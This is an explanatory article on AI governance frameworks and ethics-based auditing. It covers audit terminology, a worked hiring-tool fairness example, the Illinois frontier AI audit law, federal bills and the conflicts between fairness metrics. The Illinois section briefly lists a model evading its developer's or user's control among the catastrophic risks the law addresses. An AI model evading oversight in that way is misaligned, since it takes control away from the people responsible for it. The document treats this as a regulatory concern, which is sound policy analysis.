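# AI governance frameworks and the auditing of AI systems against ethical standards

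## What does it mean to audit an AI system against ethical standards?

An AI audit is a structured check of evidence about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, with a reported conclusion. The criteria usually come from a governance framework, which is a set of principles, laws, standards or company rules on how people should develop and use AI and who is accountable for it. An ethics-based audit uses moral principles or norms as its criteria, such as fairness, privacy or the avoidance of harm. Some companies commission audits of their own products, a few laws require audits, and academics and journalists conduct others without being asked. The audited systems range from software that ranks job applicants to the most capable general-purpose models.

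People use the word "audit" more loosely than these definitions suggest. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds no settled understanding of the term "algorithmic audit," which in a law may mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the relevant data. Auditors in older fields define their terms more precisely, and most of those terms also apply to AI audits.

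### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), general guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor obtains objective evidence and evaluates how far it fulfils the audit criteria. A management system is the set of policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives.

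Suppose a retailer buys a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for shop jobs. The retailer has promised to hire fairly, and its purchasing policy requires that every group of applicants reach the shortlist at no less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. Before renewing the contract, the retailer hires an outside firm to check the tool. In ISO's terms, the retailer is the audit client, the vendor is the auditee, the firm is the auditor and the four-fifths rule is the criterion.

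The firm obtains a year of records, which show that the tool shortlisted 120 of the 400 men who applied and 84 of the 400 women. Audit evidence must be relevant to the criterion and verifiable, so the firm checks these figures against the retailer's own application files. The selection rates are 30% for men and 21% for women, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70. Because this is below 0.80, the audit finding is a nonconformity. The audit conclusion, which takes into account the audit's purpose and all its findings, is that the tool did not meet the retailer's policy when shortlisting applicants for shop jobs that year.

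The retailer's board, a regulator or a rejected applicant may also rely on the audit's result without being able to repeat the work, so the report's value to them depends on how well they can trust the auditor and see what the auditor did. The conclusion is also narrower than it may look to them, because it does not explain why fewer women reached the shortlist and may no longer hold when the vendor next updates the tool. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) therefore considers an audit strong when it is clear about the questions it left out, the thresholds it used and the weaknesses of its data. That advice comes from *Auditing AI* (Aidinoff, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026), an open-access book for general readers.

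### What makes an audit ethics-based

Ethics-based auditing is a structured process in which an auditor assesses whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity may be a person, a department or a technical system. "Ethics-based" describes the audit's criteria, not the auditor's conduct. These norms may go further than the law, so a lawful system could still fail the audit.

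An auditor who works this way takes the norm as given. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing large language models* that some definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive, so choosing between them remains a political question. A critic of the retailer might object that it should have compared equally qualified men and women instead of all applicants, and the audit cannot settle which comparison is right. On their view, audits do not make a system ethical in any universal sense, but they can bring hidden choices into the open, where the people who made them have to defend them.

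Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare an entity with predefined standards or regulations, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how a system works in order to find and control hazards. A compliance audit of the ranking tool could stop at the impact ratio. In a risk audit, the auditor might discover that the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, which the policy doesn't mention. The auditor would still need some norm to call this a problem, so a risk audit also depends on criteria, even though they enter later.

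### Who conducts it

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party audits the organisation, either directly or through an agent. Independent bodies such as certifiers and regulators conduct third-party audits. Under this scheme, the firm in the hiring case is a second-party auditor because it acts for the vendor's customer, even though it is outside both companies. Writers on AI mostly distinguish only between internal and external audits, and often call any external audit "third-party".

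The distinction between internal and external audits matters because more independent auditors tend to have less access. Internal auditors can see a company's processes, but Mökander and colleagues warn that they may collude with the people they audit, and that managers may ignore recommendations that threaten the business. External auditors ease concerns about self-reporting, but trade secrets and privacy rules may keep them from the evidence they need. According to Diakopoulos, an internal audit's value to outsiders depends on the power and independence of the unit that conducts it. If a product team examines its own product, he would rather call that an "evaluation" or "assurance" than an audit.

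External audits also differ in access and purpose. In an adversarial audit, outsiders without privileged access probe a system, mainly to expose harm. In a collaborative audit, the company opens its records and works with the auditor, and the main aim is to give assurance. Mökander and colleagues favour collaboration for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, arguing that their developers hold most of the expertise and resources an evaluation needs. They concede that this raises reasonable doubts about the auditor's independence.

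### Governance, model and application

The same paper gives the most useful breakdown of what an audit examines. If the CV tool runs on a language model that the vendor licenses from a larger developer, the audit has three things to examine, and each requires different evidence.

A governance audit examines the organisation that develops the model. The auditor reviews its management structures, maps who is responsible for what, and creates an audit trail, meaning a dated record of how the developer designed, trained and tested the model. The audit requires the deepest access, including access to documents, staff and training data. The full report normally goes to the developer's management and is not published.

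A model audit examines the model itself, after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggest starting with four characteristics: performance on a range of tasks, robustness to unexpected inputs, information security (how hard it is to extract training data) and truthfulness. An auditor could measure truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions across 38 subject areas that yields a percentage score. A high score would not show that the model is truthful in a specialised field.

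An application audit examines the finished product, here the CV tool. It reviews the tool's function by checking whether its purpose is legal and ethical and whether it fits the uses that the model's developer intended. It also assesses impact, meaning how the tool's outputs affect people, both before and after release. Much of this is possible with black-box access, in which the auditor submits inputs and observes outputs without seeing how the system works internally.

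The retailer's test of shortlisting rates belongs to the application layer, and a clean model audit could not have replaced it. What counts as unjust discrimination depends on context and varies between jurisdictions, so auditors can find biased training data by examining the model but learn little about whether a particular employer treats a particular group unjustly. Nor could they tell from shortlisting rates whether the model had memorised people's personal details from its training data. Mökander and colleagues therefore want the findings of each audit to inform the others. Model auditors document known weaknesses, application auditors check whether the vendor took account of them, and governance auditors check whether the developer has any process for learning from problems that arise in use.

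The case for looking beyond the model is even stronger for frontier developers, which train models at or near the limit of current capability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the risk of the whole from one component. A model that a company uses only internally can cause harm, as can lax security around it, and tests of released products would miss both.

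### Neighbouring terms

Several activities overlap with auditing, and people in the field do not always keep them apart. The table applies each to the retailer's tool.

| Term | Meaning | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Measurement or analysis of a system's properties | An engineer runs test CVs through the tool and records its errors |
| Impact assessment | An account, often by the organisation itself, of whom a system may affect and how | The retailer lists groups that the tool could disadvantage and plans safeguards |
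| Audit | A structured check of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion | The outside firm compares shortlisting records with the four-fifths rule |
| Certification | A third party's written statement that something meets a named standard | A certifier attests that the vendor's management system meets a standard |
| Assurance | The wider activity of giving others justified confidence in a claim | The board weighs the audit, the certificate and regular monitoring before it trusts the tool |

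Evaluation and audit are the two terms most often confused. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that operates it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit may use both, but it also involves a qualified party who works systematically from evidence to assure others that a claim is accurate or that the auditee meets a standard. An error rate on a benchmark, however carefully measured, is therefore not yet an audit result. It becomes evidence in an audit once someone compares it with a criterion and takes responsibility for the comparison.

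Certification requires more than an audit does. According to Mökander and colleagues, it first requires a predefined standard and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. One such institution is accreditation, the formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. An internal audit or an open-ended search for risks can be thorough and useful without leading to a certificate.

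Finally, audits provide different degrees of assurance, so two reports called "audits" may justify very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for audits of frontier developers, ranging from level one, where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, to level four, where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They judged in January 2026 that the best existing practice reached level one, and that levels three and four were not yet feasible.

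### How AI auditing began

Mökander and colleagues trace AI auditing as a field of study to 2014, when Christian Sandvig and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms*, on research methods for detecting discrimination on internet platforms. The academics and journalists who took up the idea tested platforms from outside, which required no permission. They fed a platform chosen inputs and searched the outputs for patterns of error or bias, or they set up "sock puppets", simulated users whose accounts recorded what the platform showed them. They ran these tests after release, when the platforms had already affected people.

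Two 2020 publications proposed giving auditors inside access to AI developers. In January, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework for internal audits during development, since harms that emerge after release can be hard or impossible to trace to their source. The framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering the documents that the development process produces), testing and reflection. In April, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors from companies and universities, called for third-party audits, in which independent auditors would have privileged, secure access to private information and assess whether developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. A follow-up, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), explained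 that developers must follow best practices "and be seen to follow them", but cannot publish much of the proof.

That call has been only partly answered. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues observed that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products. When developers granted deeper access, they mostly did so under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw, and the developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

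### Where the criteria come from

Governance frameworks form four layers, which differ in who writes them and in the consequences of a breach. The most general layer consists of voluntary ethical principles, such as the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. Laws are binding, and some require audits. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires independent audits where employers use AI systems to inform employment decisions. Technical standards, from bodies such as ISO, turn general aims into requirements for processes or products, and are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them mandatory. Company policies, the most local layer, include the retailer's purchasing rule and the safety policies of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assess those developers against their own stated policies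 as well as regulation and industry best practice.

An ethical principle, a law, a technical standard and a company policy can all address the same commitment, such as the principle that employers should treat applicants fairly. Discrimination law makes some kinds of unfair treatment unlawful, a technical standard might set out how a vendor should look for bias, and the retailer's policy sets the figure of four-fifths. An auditor who had only the principle would have to decide which kinds of unfair treatment to look for, how to test for them, and what figure to use.

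Frameworks and audits therefore depend on each other. Frameworks provide the criteria for audits and create demand for them, since the retailer would hardly have paid for a check that no policy, law or contract called for. Audits give the people who write and enforce a framework information on whether anyone follows it. Either half can fail. Mökander and colleagues found in 2023 that standards for language models had yet to emerge, which left compliance auditors with little to compare a model against. Audit results may also go unused. Diakopoulos stresses that an audit does not guarantee accountability, because somebody else has to understand its results and act on them. The firm that found an impact ratio of 0.70 has no power to withdraw the tool. Whether the vendor must repair it, or the retailer must stop using it, depends on the contract, the policy and the law.

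## How do governance frameworks create a demand for audits?

The retailer in the hiring example commissioned an audit because of its own purchasing policy. Other companies need audits for other reasons, and those reasons largely determine who pays the auditor, who reads the report and what the consequences of a bad result are. *Auditing of AI* (2024), a literature review by Jakob Mökander, describes a mixture of top-down and bottom-up pressures for audits. Policymakers want audits that help to enforce their rules, and technology providers have their own reasons to promote them.

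### Routes from a framework to an audit

The most direct way to create demand for audits is to require them by statute. New York City requires an audit when employers use certain hiring tools, and Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have one from 2028. The legislature decides what the auditor must examine and who sees the report.

A market-access rule can create demand for audits without mentioning them. It keeps a product off the market until the maker shows that it meets legal requirements, so the maker needs evidence. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) gives the example of a service that makes hiring decisions from job applications and interview recordings. The EU's AI Act treats such a service as high-risk, so its provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. Examining a model's internals for evidence may expose trade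 secrets or personal data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that would let an auditor confirm a statement about a model without seeing the model.

Legislatures can also offer a legal advantage to companies that check their systems. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave companies a defence against the attorney general if they found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The law did not require an outside audit, but a company that wanted the defence had a reason to review its systems and keep records. Colorado's legislature has since reopened the law, first postponing its start from February to June 2026,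 so the 2024 text is not a guide to companies' present duties.

Governments also create demand for audits as buyers. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Scaramuzza and colleagues list among the top-down pressures for AI auditing, requires federal departments to keep the right to access and test the systems they use, including proprietary software, in case an audit or investigation needs it. A supplier that refuses this access risks losing the contract, so the directive also affects companies it does not regulate.

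Private buyers want similar reassurance. Emre Kazim of Holistic AI, an auditing firm, told Tech Monitor that big and medium-sized companies often ask for the firm's opinion before buying an AI system. *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, a paper on hiring algorithms, notes that either the vendor or a potential customer may pay a private auditor. The customer has more reason to want the faults found, since a vendor would usually prefer a favourable report.

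Insurers and investors could also demand audits, since both can lose money when an AI product fails. There is little evidence that investors do so. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) reports little agreement among auditors interviewed in several countries that investors' awareness played a major role.

Finally, a company that adopts voluntary principles may want to check whether it follows them, or to show others that it does. The drug company AstraZeneca underwent an ethics-based audit that no law required. Mökander and Floridi observed the company's internal activities for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit. Their paper, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), reports that the main difficulties were ones large multinationals commonly face, such as getting decentralised units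 to apply common standards, deciding what the audit should cover and measuring its effects.

| Route and case | Who pays | Who reads the result | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute: Illinois | The developer | The developer and state officials; the public gets a redacted copy | Publicity, and possibly a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| Market access: a hiring service in the EU | The provider | The provider, any outside assessor and regulators who ask | The provider must fix the product before selling it |
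| Legal advantage: Colorado's 2024 text | The company | The company, and the attorney general if the company uses the defence | The company must cure the violation or lose the defence |
| Procurement: Canada | The government, when it uses its right to test | The department that uses the system | The department can demand changes or stop using the system |
| Business customers: Holistic AI's clients | The customer or the vendor | Mainly the customer | The vendor may lose the sale |
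| Voluntary principles: AstraZeneca | The company | Mainly its own managers | The managers decide |

### The Illinois audit mandate

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had transparency and reporting laws for large AI developers. Illinois went significantly further by requiring an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

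The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer". A frontier developer is one that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material changes. It is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Both tests measure size, which is only a rough guide to danger. A start-up with a very capable model would be exempt while its revenue stayed below the threshold, and a rich company would be exempt if its models achieved similar capabilities without exceeding the computing threshold.

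**What the auditor checks.** The criteria are the requirements of the Act's Section 10. Chief among them is that the developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

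- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Unfair hiring and leaks of personal data fall outside this definition, however many people they affect.

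The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and the risks from models it uses only internally. Section 10 also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Illinois General Assembly did not create a licence for auditors or say which standards it meant.

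**Access and reporting.** The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking. In a signed report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also include the audit's methods, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

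**Publication and retention.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. The Act entitles the two offices only to the redacted report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

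The Act lets the attorney general sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done, to publish a required document or to comply with the developer's own framework. An unfavourable audit report is not in itself a violation, although it could point the attorney general to one. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent.

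The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The framework and audit duties start a year later, and a company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after they start has 90 days before the audit duty applies. No audit has therefore taken place under the Act yet.

### Auditing a developer against its own rules

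Because the developer writes the framework, it also writes many of the criteria for its own audit. The Illinois General Assembly set the topics but left the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. If one developer promises to withhold any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to "consider additional safeguards" in that case, both could pass. The auditor would report whether each had kept its promise but would have no duty to judge whether the promise was good enough.

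The penalties may even encourage vague commitments, since a developer is liable for breaking its own framework and a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one. A developer can also weaken a commitment it finds too expensive, provided that it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

An audit on these terms is still useful. Outsiders can read a published framework and compare it with those of competitors, but only an auditor with inside access can check whether staff follow it. The assessment of internal controls also covers whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework, which matters whatever the framework contains. A legislature or regulator could narrow the remaining gap, which is in the criteria, by setting minimum requirements for the frameworks. Auditing developers against industry best practice as well as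 their own policies, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would also help.

The Act also allows federal law to take over some of this work in the future. Under Section 17, the state agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions, including a requirement for independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A developer that declares that it intends to follow a designated federal rule complies with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets that rule, and breaking the federal rule then violates the Illinois Act. This lets companies avoid duplicate audits but does not reward them for voluntary ones.

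### Federal bills and other state laws

Congress has considered two versions of a federal audit mandate in 2026, both from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released the first, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, in early June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would require the leading developers to be audited twice a year and would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. The auditors would be independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates to assess AI systems.

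Much of the opposition concerned the freeze. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would displace so many state laws. Others found the safety provisions too weak. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

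On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower, stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two co-sponsors from each party. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license and oversee the IVOs. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and licensing rules for IVOs. The bill thus addresses how demanding a framework must be and who is qualified to audit it, both of which Illinois left open. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" and its narrower limits on state law.

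The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit proposal in September, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind.

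A law can create demand for audits well before there are enough competent auditors to meet it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that no independent private assurance market exists yet, so the government must do the work at first and gradually hand it over to private assurers it has approved. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) raises the more basic problem that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most.

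Two other states have started with laws about auditors. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a bill. Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider that bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). California passed SB 813, which deals with standards for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Of the three states, only Illinois has ordered frontier developers to commission an audit.

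CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills up to June 2026, helps explain why the Illinois mandate relies so heavily on developers' own rules. The strictest state proposals won little support, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Several leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a legislature could make them compulsory without agreeing on an acceptable level of risk.

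### What auditors say about their clients

Most of these laws are too new for us to know how companies respond to them. The best evidence on why companies commission audits comes from Schiff and colleagues, who interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. They approached 100 people through LinkedIn, organisations' websites and personal contacts. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and the other five had internal auditors.

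Interviewees discussed regulation more than any other motive. It came up in 104 of the 324 quotes about motives (32%), and reputation came up in 69 (21%). Interviewees mentioned the EU's AI Act far more often than any other regulatory development, although it was then only a proposal. Reputational motives often followed a public scandal and were mixed with others, including a wish to keep customers' and employees' trust. Several interviewees stressed the role of individual executives who believed in the work. One auditor in Singapore said that clients who began out of fear of the media or regulators soon found a more practical reason, which was to avoid using models that worked badly.

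The audits focused narrowly on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand why a system produced a given output). Schiff and colleagues attribute this to regulators' emphasis on managing technical risks. Clients often based the scope of testing on regulation, and some software firms sold tools for only these three principles. Auditors spoke mainly to data scientists, managers and compliance staff, and seldom to the public or vulnerable groups. Almost every audit produced a technical report, but nearly all the reports were for the client's internal use. Many auditors had no specific measure of whether an audit had succeeded.

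Auditors also described serious obstacles, most often regulatory limits and uncertainty, which came up in 42 of 161 quotes about challenges (26%). Clients asked how to interpret rules that regulators had not yet clarified, and there was no standard test even for a familiar problem such as bias. An internal auditor in Canada had planned to define fairness, measure it and declare each system fair or unfair, but gave up the idea after reading more about the subject.

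Other obstacles were internal to the companies. Many had no inventory of their models and could not say where their data came from or which models used it. Some lacked the demographic data that a fairness test needs. Teams worked separately or had competing priorities, and auditors struggled to find the people who could answer their questions. "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits," said one auditor in the United Kingdom. Much of the work was helping clients build basic records, which is closer to consulting, and many interviewees doubted that they were doing "true" auditing.

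The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT. Since then, the EU's AI Act has become law, and New York City's hiring law, which interviewees were anticipating, has taken effect. Illinois has extended mandatory auditing beyond the bias tests that dominated in 2022 to cover catastrophic risks, and its publication rule departs from the practice of keeping reports inside the company. Some of the old complaints would still be fair. Frontier AI auditors in Illinois, for example, will have to work out which "generally accepted" standards apply, because the field has few.

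### Does law matter more than ethics guidelines?

The interviews suggest that regulation does create demand for audits, but the evidence is limited. Most of the interviewees worked for firms that sell audits or related services, which have an interest in telling clients that regulation is coming. The researchers counted quotes, not audits or spending, and they heard about clients' motives mainly from auditors. Not all the auditors thought the law had much immediate force. One in the United States expected that companies "will not feel the heat for several years", pointing to how little effort many had made to comply with the EU's data protection law.

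Few laws required an AI audit in 2022, so companies were responding largely to laws they expected. The prospect of regulation apparently brought auditors some clients, but the lack of settled rules gave other companies a reason not to budget for the work. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also links the growth of the audit business to a wave of policy activity.

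AstraZeneca's audit shows that a company can act on its principles without a legal order. But it is a single case, and drug companies are more used to outside scrutiny than most. Frontier developers are a harder test because several published safety policies well before any state required them to. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2026, however, those policies had not by themselves led to regular audits with deep access.

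On this evidence, existing or expected laws are a stronger reason to commission an audit than ethics guidelines, although none of these studies measured how many audits each motive produced. Ethics guidelines have more influence on an audit's content. Schiff and colleagues' interviewees named the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI and NIST's voluntary framework among the documents that shaped their work, and used them to interpret legal requirements that were still vague.

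## How does an ethical principle become something an auditor can check?

Before an auditor can check a principle such as fairness, somebody has to turn it into a requirement, choose a metric to measure how far a system meets that requirement, and set the threshold at which the system passes. The auditor can then collect evidence and report a finding. Each step makes the question easier to answer but leaves out part of the principle, and people other than the auditor make most of the decisions.

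### From principle to finding

Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool to screen 200 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 100 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 60 are. The tool accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

The employer's managers have adopted the principle of fairness from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. As Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki explain in *Ethics-based AI auditing* (2024), the guidelines include both substantive fairness, meaning equal opportunity and freedom from bias, and procedural fairness, meaning people can contest a decision and seek redress.

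The managers then write a requirement that the tool not put either group at a substantial disadvantage in selection. A legislature or standards body could have written this requirement instead. It does not cover procedural fairness, since a tool could meet it while giving rejected applicants no way to object. It also does not cover fairness between individuals, the idea that similar people should be treated similarly, because it compares only groups.

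The next step is to choose a metric. New York City's law specifies the impact ratio for employers there, but where the law doesn't specify a metric, the organisation must choose one itself. Laine and colleagues cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. The employer picks the impact ratio, which depends only on how many people from each group apply and how many the tool selects, so the result doesn't account for applicants' qualifications.

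The employer sets the threshold at 0.8, following the four-fifths rule of thumb in US employment guidance. This turns a matter of degree into a pass or a fail. Ratios of 0.79 and 0.40 both fail, although the second is far worse, and a ratio of 0.81 passes even though the tool still selects group B less often.

The employer's records limit the evidence an auditor can gather. To calculate an impact ratio, the auditor needs to know each applicant's group, which privacy rules may stop the employer from recording. To compare error rates, the auditor would also need to know which applicants were qualified, but an employer seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The figures of 100 and 60 would therefore have to come from somebody's judgement, which could be biased.

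The tool selects 80 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants from group A, or 45% of the group. It selects 48 qualified and 14 unqualified applicants from group B, or 31%. Dividing 31 by 45 gives an impact ratio of 0.69, so the auditor reports a nonconformity. The tool would have had to select 72 people from group B to pass, ten more than it did. The finding is correct, but someone who read only the ratio might wrongly assume that the tool rejects qualified people from group B more often than qualified people from group A.

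### One tool, three verdicts

The employer could have chosen a different metric. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines several fairness criteria for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Three of them carry over to hiring:

- Statistical parity requires the tool to select the same share of each group. At 45% and 31%, the tool fails, and the gap is too wide even for the four-fifths rule, which is a looser version of this criterion.
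- Error rate balance requires the tool to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. It rejects 20% of the qualified applicants and accepts 10% of the unqualified ones in each, so it passes.
- Predictive parity requires the people selected from each group to be equally likely to be qualified. Of those selected, 80 out of 90 in group A are qualified (89%), against 48 out of 62 in group B (77%), so the tool fails.

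A hiring manager who noticed the failure of predictive parity would have reason to trust the shortlist less for members of group B, including the 48 who are qualified.

A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a real tool made by the company Northpointe that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica called it biased after finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Northpointe answered that defendants of both races who were rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates. Chouldechova found support for both claims in the records of 6,150 defendants. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at the cutoffs under discussion but failed error rate balance, the reverse of the hiring tool's result. Over two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants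 in the data reoffended.

### Why the criteria conflict

That difference in base rates, the share of each group that has the property the tool is trying to predict, explains the conflict. Chouldechova derives it from an equation that holds for any group. In hiring terms, let *p* be the share of applicants who are qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants the tool accepts, *f* the share of unqualified applicants it accepts, and *v* the share of those selected who are qualified. Then:

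*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

The equation follows from counting applicants. In a group of *N* applicants, the tool selects *tpN* qualified ones, and for each of these it selects (1 − *v*)/*v* unqualified ones. It therefore selects *tpN*(1 − *v*)/*v* unqualified applicants in total. Dividing that by the number of unqualified applicants in the group, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives *f*.

Predictive parity means that *v* is the same for both groups. If *t* is also the same but *p* differs, *f* must differ, so the error rates cannot all be equal. The exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified person, because then *v* is 100% and *f* is zero whatever the base rates. For any other tool, better engineering can shrink the gaps but cannot remove all of them.

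Changing the hiring tool shows what each repair would cost.

| Version of the tool | Selected from A and B | Impact ratio | Qualified among those selected, A and B | Equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90 and 62 | 0.69 | 89% and 77% | Yes |
| Accepts only 6 unqualified people from B | 90 and 54 | 0.60 | 89% and 89% | No |
| Selects 90 people from each group | 90 and 90 | 1.00 | 89% and at most 67% | No |
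| Makes no mistakes | 100 and 60 | 0.60 | 100% and 100% | Yes |
| Accepts 30% of unqualified people in both groups | 110 and 90 | 0.82 | 73% and 53% | Yes |

Being stricter with group B to achieve predictive parity lowers the impact ratio. Selecting equal numbers means accepting at least 30 unqualified people from group B, because only 60 of its applicants are qualified. The last two rows show a more serious problem with relying on the four-fifths rule alone. A tool that made no mistakes would fail the rule by a wide margin, while one that accepted three times as many unqualified applicants as the original would pass.

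Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The first of their three conditions is calibration within groups, which means that, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

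The hiring figures show why. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate. Suppose unqualified applicants have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and qualified applicants have the same average score, *y*. For group A, where half the applicants are qualified, 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5. For group B, where 30% are qualified, 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.3. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every unqualified applicant scores zero and every qualified applicant scores one.

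Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect, so tolerating small differences helps only a little. Replacing the software with a human panel would not remove the problem, because the proof does not depend on how the scores are produced.

### Why an audit cannot choose the criterion

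These results show which combinations of criteria are impossible, but not which criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

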